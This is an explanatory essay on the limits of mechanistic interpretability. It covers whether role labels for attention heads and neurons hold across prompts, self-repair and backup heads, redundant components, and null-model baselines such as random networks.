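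The recurrence of the roles is less informative than it sounds, because the method almost guarantees it. The researchers used the attention pattern of each head that passed the importance filter to score it for each role, then assigned it the highest-scoring role. They did not include a "none of these" option. With hundreds of heads and three labels, it would be surprising if any label went unused.

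The counts also don't measure how many individual heads changed role, because the set of heads that passed the filter changed too, from 370 to 397 in Qwen3-8B. The prompts differed as well, since the researchers analysed only problems that the model solved in both an original and an altered version. That left 15,087 problems with the facts first and 10,778 with the expression first.

Ablation gives better support for the roles, but only in some models. In the Qwen models, removing heads with any of the three roles reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did. In Llama, accuracy fell about as much whichever role the researchers removed, and in Mistral, removing random heads also reduced accuracy. The study covers only problems that the models solved, so it can't show whether the heads keep their roles when a model gets the answer wrong, which are the cases that matter most for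 safety.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

A change of dataset can make a component appear to have a completely different role, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT summarises each sentence in a vector of 768 numbers, and they called each of these numbers a neuron. (The term usually refers to a unit in a feed-forward layer.) To find out what a neuron represented, they looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most. For neuron 221, the answer depended on the dataset:

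- In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date.
- In novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or a bag.

A researcher with only the Quora data could reasonably have called this a "song meaning" neuron. The pattern was clear, and looking at more Quora questions might well have confirmed it.

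Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But top sentences for random directions in the vector space had patterns about as often (82%).

The researchers' main explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space, where similar sentences lie close together. Within each dataset, the sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. Similarly, if we listed the northernmost towns in France and in Japan, the towns on each list would have a lot in common, but we would learn about the two regions and very little about what "north" means.

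Some directions did have a more stable meaning. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's activation increased. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. The words that most often showed steady trends were common ones such as "can" and "is", so the stable meanings may be less memorable than a topic like "songs".

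Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing its examples from a large, mixed collection of text and studying only neurons that promote one particular next token. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text.

### The name circuit on new prompts

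The 26-head circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small is a harder case for sceptics, because its labels are based on interventions instead of top examples. Researchers found the circuit using prompts that repeat only one name. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on prompts that repeat both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before the part where John gives someone a drink.

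If the model simply discarded repeated names, it would have no answer left, yet it assigned "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The researchers measured this preference as a logit difference, for the full model and for the circuit on its own.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" twice, "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | (not needed) |
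| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "John" twice, "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the model it was meant to explain on the new prompts. Its faithfulness, the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's, was 0.895 on the original prompts but 1.285 and 2.586 on the two new sets.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to ablate every connection outside it. The original circuit carries information about repetition only from the second "John", so the heads that detect repeated names can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too once the other connections are ablated. The isolated circuit therefore suppresses "John" every time and gets the right answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

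The researchers then searched for circuits that fit the new prompts. They found all 26 heads again and no new name movers. They had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for the first kind of prompt and 20 for the second, which brought faithfulness to just under 0.8.

The paper concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, which mostly kept their functions, but the explanation that the model solves the task by discarding the repeated name is wrong for these prompts. "S-inhibition" (S for subject) is also too narrow a label for heads that can suppress either name. The order of the names matters too. One head in the "previous token" class attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

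Later work supports this distinction between the heads and what they do with a particular prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task. The circuits clustered by the order of the names in GPT-2 small and by smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received different signals in different clusters. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

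In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared connections and found much larger differences. In GPT-2 small, their prompts for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones.

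Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That goes further than their evidence, since unlimited templates could still fall into a few groups. But, as they acknowledge, nobody yet has a principled way to tell in advance which group a new template belongs to.

### Consistent but not specific

Whether a circuit looks stable also depends on the size of its parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components that mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of the prompts.

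The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for each prompt when those components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A second method of scoring components gave 78.4% and 4.5%. Labels for heads should therefore carry over to new prompts much better than labels for neurons.

However, the stable components were often the same for every task. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the second scoring method. A component can appear on nearly every arithmetic prompt because the model uses it for nearly everything, in which case the label "arithmetic component" is misleading even though it holds across prompts.

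### Extending a label beyond its benchmark

A label found on a benchmark describes what a component does on the benchmark's distribution of inputs. A developer who wants to rely on the label for other inputs needs a reason to think the component plays the same role there, which three kinds of evidence could provide.

The most direct way to check whether a role holds across inputs is to vary the inputs deliberately and report a separate result for each variation. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) did this for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. On the original template, the circuit alone was sufficient for 83% of the effect. That figure stayed between 81% and 88% under most of six changes to the template, but not when an adverb was added before the verb. A developer can use a result like this because it shows where the explanation works and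 one place where it doesn't. Some circuits transfer less well. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) applied circuits for relations between sentences, such as cause or contrast, to other datasets, and faithfulness on the hardest one was only 50% with 100 connections.

Varied tests can't include every input, so it would also help to know when a component changes roles. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closest to a practical warning sign in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. In 13 models, they identified the circuits for sums written in digits, such as "44 + 22 =", by finding the 1% of feed-forward neurons that contributed most. They then gave the models the same sums in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. The English circuits shared the most neurons with the digit circuits,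 about a quarter.

The same approach worked for individual sums. When a model made little use of its digit circuit on a sum written in words, its answer was almost always wrong, while heavy use made a right answer more likely but still far from certain. A monitor based on this could flag inputs where the usual mechanism isn't running, but it couldn't certify that the model's other answers are right. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness about as well as circuit use did in English and better in Spanish and Italian, though circuit use still added some information in all three languages. de Varda and colleagues say that they can't yet explain why the relationship holds or when it would fail, and that they are far from the formal guarantees that high-stakes uses would need.

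A mechanism read from the weights is the most promising basis for a general claim, because a model's weights are the same for every input. For example, the copying test for the name movers used the weights to show that these heads promote almost any name they attend to. Franco and colleagues use the weights to identify the signals that determine where a head attends. An automated procedure found a description that fitted better than chance for 63% of these signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

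Even a correct reading of a head's weights explains only how the head responds to its input, which depends on the rest of the network and on the prompt. The name movers will copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so when a prompt repeats both names, earlier heads may direct the name movers' attention to the wrong one.

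## What happens when components interact and replace one another

The fourth step in the argument from labels to trust is that a component keeps its role when it interacts with others. An ablation compares a whole model with the same model minus one part, so it doesn't show what that part does by itself, because the result also depends on everything still running.

### Two heads that can each do the job

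Suppose a model has two attention heads, A and B, that can each copy the right name into the answer. The answer is right if at least one of them works.

| Heads running | Answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | right |
| B only | right |
| A only | right |
| neither | wrong |

Suppose either of two attention heads can sustain a behaviour without the other. A researcher who ablates them one at a time sees no change and labels both irrelevant, but deleting both destroys the behaviour. The measurements were correct, but each showed only that removing one head changes nothing while the other is still running.

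Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two causes, A and B, would each have produced it alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces the problem with such cases to the assumption that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Neither A nor B meets that definition, because the other would still have produced the effect. Interventions based on this definition therefore systematically miss causes that are similar and act at the same time.

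A researcher can detect both heads by switching A and B off and then restoring them one at a time, because either one brings back the right answer. If the model needed both heads, restoring only one would reveal nothing, but removing one would show that it matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that combining the two kinds of test gives more complete circuits than removal alone, with less variation between random seeds.

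Testing combinations directly soon takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776. Testing every pair would still miss a behaviour that any one of three heads can produce.

### One gate for each head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid testing heads one by one by adjusting all of them together. Their method has four steps:

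1. Give each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The model's own weights stay fixed.
2. Adjust the gates to make the correct text in a task's dataset as probable as possible.
3. Starting from the result, adjust the gates again with a slight pressure to open.
4. Go back to the result of step 2 and adjust the gates with a slight pressure to close.

In simplified form, each adjustment minimises

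loss = −log P(correct text | gates) − λ × Σ σ⁻¹(gate)

The function σ⁻¹ (the inverse sigmoid) increases as a gate opens, and the researchers clip it to keep the pressure weak. A positive λ rewards open gates, a negative λ rewards closed ones, and step 2 uses λ = 0. A gate that matters to the task should resist the pressure, while one that doesn't should go wherever the pressure pushes it. If g₊ is the gate's value after step 3 and g₋ its value after step 4, the labels are as follows:

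| Label | g₊ | g₋ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | g₋ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − g₊ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | g₊ × (1 − g₋) |

Pressure to open the gates leaves those of heads A and B both open, while pressure to close them can shut either one, provided the other stays open. If A's gate shuts, A is labeled "irrelevant" and B "facilitating", but another run could reverse the labels. Nam and colleagues expect such reversals wherever a model has several circuits that are each sufficient for a task.

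The study covered four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks, with ten random seeds for each combination. Across the tasks, 84.0% of heads had a facilitation or interference score of 0.5 or more in at least one run, but far fewer did in every run. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every run | Interfering in at least one |
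|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

On syntax, the percentage of heads labelled helpful in at least one run and the percentage labelled harmful in at least one run add up to more than 100% for each model. At least 19% to 29% of heads, depending on the model, must therefore have received both labels. Two people who each ran the method once, with different seeds, could have reached opposite conclusions about such a head.

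Requiring the same label in every run is a strict test, and noise in the fitting could explain some of the gap. If each run had a 10% chance of mislabelling a truly facilitating head, only 35% of such heads would get the right label in all ten runs. But about a quarter of heads scored as facilitating on syntax overall, so even with that error rate, about 9% of heads would be labelled facilitating in every run, compared with the actual figure of about 1%. Labels were more consistent for mathematics, probably because the task requires more of the heads (52.6% scored as facilitating), which leaves less choice about which ones to keep.

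For each task, the distribution of scores was almost the same in all four models, with an average correlation of 99.2% and a minimum of 94.9%. Roughly the same proportion of heads therefore plays each role in every model, although a particular head may play different roles in different runs.

The scores also predicted the effects of ablation. Nam and colleagues switched off heads in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads left its probability about the same. They kept the other gates set as in step 3, so the test supports each label in the setting that produced it but doesn't show whether the label would hold in a different one.

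### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-known example of one component replacing another came from the name task in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because the eight backup name movers compensated. Researchers now call this self-repair.

Before the knockout, only four of the backups closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Studying these heads in the intact model would have suggested several different labels.

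Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time.

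When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect doesn't mean a component is unimportant, and that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

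Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads and ordinary text. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

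Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. In this case, no other component takes over the removed head's function, but an ablation score would look the same as if one had.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit research can cope with self-repair reasonably well, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually stand out even after partial repair. That is a fair defence of using ablation to find important heads, but it is less reassuring when ablation finds that a head is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda also saw "backup" name movers moving names in ordinary text without any ablation, so "backup" describes these heads' role in one task.

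### Taking over or letting go

When a model loses a component, another can compensate by starting to support the answer or by no longer opposing it. McDougall and colleagues found both in the name task. The two negative name movers explained 39% of the self-repair because they had less to suppress once the name movers were gone. The backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. Instead of just removing this signal, they varied it from full strength (1) through zero to fully reversed (−1), and measured what 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the results fitted a straight line:

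contribution = baseline + γ × signal strength

In 52 cases γ was negative, so the contribution rose as the signal weakened. Several of these neurons opposed the verdict in the intact model and supported it once the disturbance was large enough. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9. Its weights stayed the same, but a label such as "interfering" would have become wrong as the disturbance grew.

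If this account is right, a researcher could replace the label with the line, which describes how the neuron behaves at any signal strength between 1 and −1. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion that fits may differ for other directions. A negative γ could also mean either that a part stops opposing the answer or that it starts supporting it. The rule may therefore cover both mechanisms in the name task without showing that they are the same.

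Components also adjust to each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. So if a label describes what a head writes to the residual stream, the next layer may remove some of that output. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on named circuits, was one of the two families without this pattern.

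### Self-repair as models grow

Standard tests may not reveal which components are backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, whether researchers examine its activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it. Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice:

score = effect with the main heads removed − effect with the main heads present

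In their version of the name task, removing the three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The new score ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

Gong and colleagues also tried the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The heads it selected completed a circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Researchers must already know which main heads to remove, so they can't use the method to search for backups to a mechanism nobody has found.

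Self-repair may weaken as models grow, at least in the name task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. In each model, they ablated enough retrieval heads to reduce the direct support for the right name by 0.5.

| Model | Support removed | Restored by the rest of the model | Remaining loss |
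|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | about 0.55 | about −0.05 (a slight gain) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.50 | about 0.12 | about 0.38 |

One reason is that the smaller model's suppression heads held the answer back by about 1.1 in normal operation, compared with 0.2 in the larger model, so they had more suppression to release. The trend also appeared in a second model family, OPT. These results don't show that all self-repair is weak in large models. McGrath and colleagues found a good deal of it at 7 billion parameters, on a different task and with whole layers ablated, and 12 billion parameters is still small by current standards.

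Weaker self-repair partly helps researchers, because the effect of ablating a head then better indicates how much that head contributes. But it also creates a risk for developers, since damage that is almost harmless in a small model may be harmful in a larger one.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even without self-repair, we may not learn what a part does by finding out which task fails without it. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a system that engineers understand completely. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari games console.

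"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each of a processor's transistors in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and tested whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of disabling the transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

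(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) A researcher could label some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", and the label would correctly predict the effect of disabling them. But no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that the processor uses for whatever program is running. Jonas and Kording call the finding grossly misleading and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

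The comparison applies most directly to labels assigned by ablating components and seeing which benchmark scores fall. A "mathematics head" may be no more specific to mathematics than a transistor is to Donkey Kong when removing it stops only that game from loading. The test also ended when a game drew its first frame, so some of the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect could be essential to something that happens later.

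The analogy is weaker in other ways. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the software in memory, and the processor that runs them is general-purpose hardware. A language model's abilities are stored largely in its weights, which gives more reason to expect some of its parts to specialise. Attention heads are also much larger parts of their system than transistors are, and Jonas and Kording accept that disabling larger parts, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions.

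They also say that their experiment would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the processor was running. Interpretability researchers can get similar control with path patching, which supports the label "name mover". The labels "facilitating" and "interfering" don't have that support, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show what a head computes.

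### Declaring a part harmless

Suppose heads A and B can each make a model refuse to write malware. A company wants a smaller model, so it tests removing each head separately. The model still refuses without A or without B, so the company deletes both, and the smaller model no longer refuses. The company would have seen the problem if it had tested B again after deleting A, but a list of labels from the original model gives no reason to do so.

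Calling a component harmless can therefore mean only that the rest of the model, in its current state, works without it on the inputs tested. Ordinary engineering can change that state. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, though they deliberately did it badly. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70, but the model's output fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model compensated. A component that seemed irrelevant before compression may be necessary afterwards.

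A component may produce unwanted behaviour that an ablation test misses. For example, a dormant head that can produce a harmful behaviour would pass the same test as a head that does nothing.

### Removing the bad part

If components A and B can each produce a harmful behaviour, deleting A leaves the model able to produce it. While B is inactive, the developer may have good evidence that A is responsible but none about B. The harmful outputs could stop for a while after A is deleted if B takes over only on some prompts.

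Causal head gating gives little evidence that a model has a fixed set of bad parts. For every model and task, at most 1.3% of heads interfered in all ten runs. Most "interfering" labels depended on which other heads were active, so deleting several such heads at once could have effects that the individual labels don't predict.

Even gates fitted to preserve an ability can damage it. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to stop a model from inferring a task from examples while preserving its ability to follow written instructions. They then tested the gates on six tasks left out of the fitting. On the task of turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 0%, as intended, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. Instruction-following held up well on only three of the six.

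After removing a component, a developer can at least apply Gong and colleagues' test to the others by ablating them again and checking whether any have become more important. If the test finds a backup, the developer would have to remove that too and repeat the test. Each round covers only the prompts used in it, so it would miss a backup that responds to some other kind of prompt.

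## Whether the labels could be artefacts of the analysis

A label can be an artefact, meaning the method would have produced it even if no component had the role. This differs from the case where a component changes roles between prompts or has a backup, because that component does have a role. Researchers can check for artefacts by running the same method on a null model, a comparison system in which the role can't exist.

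### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known null model. The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found spots in the salmon whose activity seemed to follow the task.

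A typical scan divides a brain into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one separately. If every test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a scan of a brain with no activity will produce about 6,500 false alarms. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. When Bennett and colleagues did so, no active clusters remained. *Go Figure*, an article about brain images, points out that the study's only message was to correct for the number of tests, although people often cite it as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 41% of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 reported no formal correction.

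### The same arithmetic for attention heads

Suppose researchers test each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for eight functions and assign a label whenever p < 0.05. If no head has any of the functions, they can still expect about 410 labels:

1,024 × 8 = 8,192 tests  
8,192 × 0.05 ≈ 410 labels

If the tests are independent, about 286 heads will get one label, 59 will get several and 679 will get none. This would look like a reasonable taxonomy, with many specialists and a few generalists.

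The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/8,192, or about 0.000006. This keeps the chance of even one false label below 5%, but it can miss real roles. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false labels among those assigned. Even the uncorrected count helps, because chance could explain most of 500 labels but at most about 14% of 3,000.

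Few published taxonomies work this way. Pande and colleagues come close, since they applied a 5% threshold to every pair of head and role in BERT, but chance explains very few of their labels. Only 1.8% of their p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. A head exactly at their cut-off would be 18 times as likely to have a p-value in that range as one below 0.05, so false alarms should make up only about 0.1% of their tests.

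The figure of 410 doesn't apply to the eight-function study by Ma and colleagues, who ranked the heads and applied a cutoff instead of testing each one for significance. But some heads will rank highest in any network. For example, Jiang and colleagues' rule of labelling the top 10% of heads for each function would also label 10% of the heads in a network with random weights.

Intervention can show that labels like these are not due to chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the heads labelled "retrieval" did far more damage than masking random heads, which would not have happened if chance had produced the labels. This supports the set as a whole, but not every head in it. Chance remains a possible explanation where masking the labelled heads did no extra damage, as with calculation in Yi-1.5-6B. It is not a plausible explanation for the name movers in GPT-2, because patching, analysis of the weights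 and successful predictions all support that label. Labels based only on looking at attention maps, such as Bahador's "text detector", have no such support.

### A randomly initialised BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem as the salmon study, along with some harder ones. In its main demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

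The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they expect it would remove the correlations. The correction wouldn't remove the probe's success, which has a different cause. A random network turns each word into an arbitrary vector, but it uses the same vector every time, so the average of these vectors still reflects whether a review contains "wonderful" or "awful". The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, even though the network hasn't computed it.

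The paper separates four ways for an explanation to fail, and the BERT demonstration combines the first and the last.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with role labels |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests | The 410 chance labels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | One label per head, when most heads have several roles |
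| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two sets of labels that match the same behaviour |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and claim another | A probe detects sentiment, and a paper says that the layer computes it |

A fairer baseline than guessing is the score that the same method gets on random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

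One study compared trained BERT with 100 random versions of the model. On one task, probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. This doesn't show that the other layers do nothing, because so much of the answer is already in the words that a network can add little.

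Some results pass the test. In Pythia-160m, a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation using the word embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, which is good evidence that the model learns some geography beyond what its embeddings contain.

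Applying this to a whole taxonomy requires correcting for the number of tests. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below about 0.01, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 8,192 tests would take more than 160,000 networks. An option that needs fewer networks is to record the highest score that any head gets for any function in each random network, and to label a head in the trained model only if its score beats 95% of those maximum scores.

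### Interpretable features in random networks

Labelling features instead of heads doesn't avoid the problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model explained each sampled feature from text that activated it, then had to use the explanation to tell correctly marked examples of the feature from incorrectly marked ones.

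In the largest model, explanations for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained one, though the gap was wider in small models. The researchers also fed the trained model a fresh random vector every time a word appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore require some regularity in the activations, but it can be very simple. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, even in late layers, while those in the trained model became less tied to particular words with depth. An explanation such as "active on the word 'because'" can be accurate but give no information about what a network has learned.

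Part of the reason may be that random layers preserve structure already present in text. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each feature is active and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z hasn't, so an autoencoder may still find the same features. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. They argue that a high average score isn't enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail on trained models.

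There is less evidence about circuits in random networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, mention in one sentence of an appendix that they found several explanations for untrained networks that "happen to implement a logic gate". Those networks did compute the gate, so finding a circuit for it wasn't a false positive like the salmon's brain activity. Their results for trained networks are more troubling.

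### Two explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation of a given kind. One network learned XOR, which outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A circuit in it starts with two neurons that are each most active when neither input is on, less active when one is on, and least active when both are.

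To describe such a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as "on". For the first neuron, a cut-off of −0.003 makes it a "not both" detector and a cut-off of 0.321 makes it a "neither" detector. The second neuron can also be described in both ways, with cut-offs of 0.230 and 0.693.

| Inputs on | Activation | Read as "not both" | Read as "neither" | Right answer |
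|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | high | on | on | no |
| One | middle | on | off | yes |
| Two | low | off | off | no |

The right answer is "yes" exactly when "not both" is on and "neither" is off. One interpretation is that the first neuron detects "not both" and the second detects "neither". Another swaps the labels. Both fit the activations and the answers on every input, so no amount of further data of this kind could distinguish them. The researchers found 24 interpretations of this circuit, and 114,230 across the network's 59 circuits.

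A complete description of the neuron would say that it has three levels. A role label is never a complete description, and anyone who calls a component a "neither detector" has already chosen a cut-off.

It's hard to know how far this extends to language models. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but fell when a network had to learn several gates at once. Language models are vastly larger and learn vastly more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over, but say someone would need to show why it disappears.

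### Where the names come from

Chance and cut-offs affect which component gets a label, but researchers choose the list of available labels separately, often before they look at the model. Ma and colleagues took their eight functions from cognitive science frameworks, and introduce them by describing how the frontal lobe recalls knowledge and other brain areas handle language and reasoning. Zheng and colleagues say that heads in their "Knowledge Recalling" stage recall stored knowledge "similar to humans". But the heads they place there include one that concentrates on a single answer option and one that favours negative expressions, and neither sounds much like recall.

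Neuroscientists call this risk reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain area that a person is using a particular mental function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Poldrack's 2006 paper on the problem, which arises because a single brain area can serve more than one function. Suppose an area is active in 80% of memory tasks and 40% of other tasks, and one task in five involves memory. Out of 100 tasks, the area will be active in 16 memory tasks and 32 others. When the area is active, then, the task involves memory only a third of the time, even though the area is active twice as often in memory tasks as in other tasks.

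The same mistake is easy to make with an "inference head". The label may fairly summarise a study in which the head was important for inference questions, but someone who later sees the head active can't conclude that the model is inferring anything. They would also need to know how often the head is active when the model isn't inferring.

A fixed list also can't show whether a different list would have been better. Ma and colleagues' probe could only find heads for the eight functions on their list. A useful control would be to run the same procedure with categories that are plainly not mental faculties, such as the topic of the question or the length of the answer. If "short answer" heads turned out to be as distinct as "inference" heads, there would be little reason to prefer the psychological names.

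### Statistical tests for circuits

A random network is one comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compare circuits with other parts of the same model, and they also test circuits against an ideal. The ideal has three requirements:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round.
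- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains carries no information about how the full model performs.
- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

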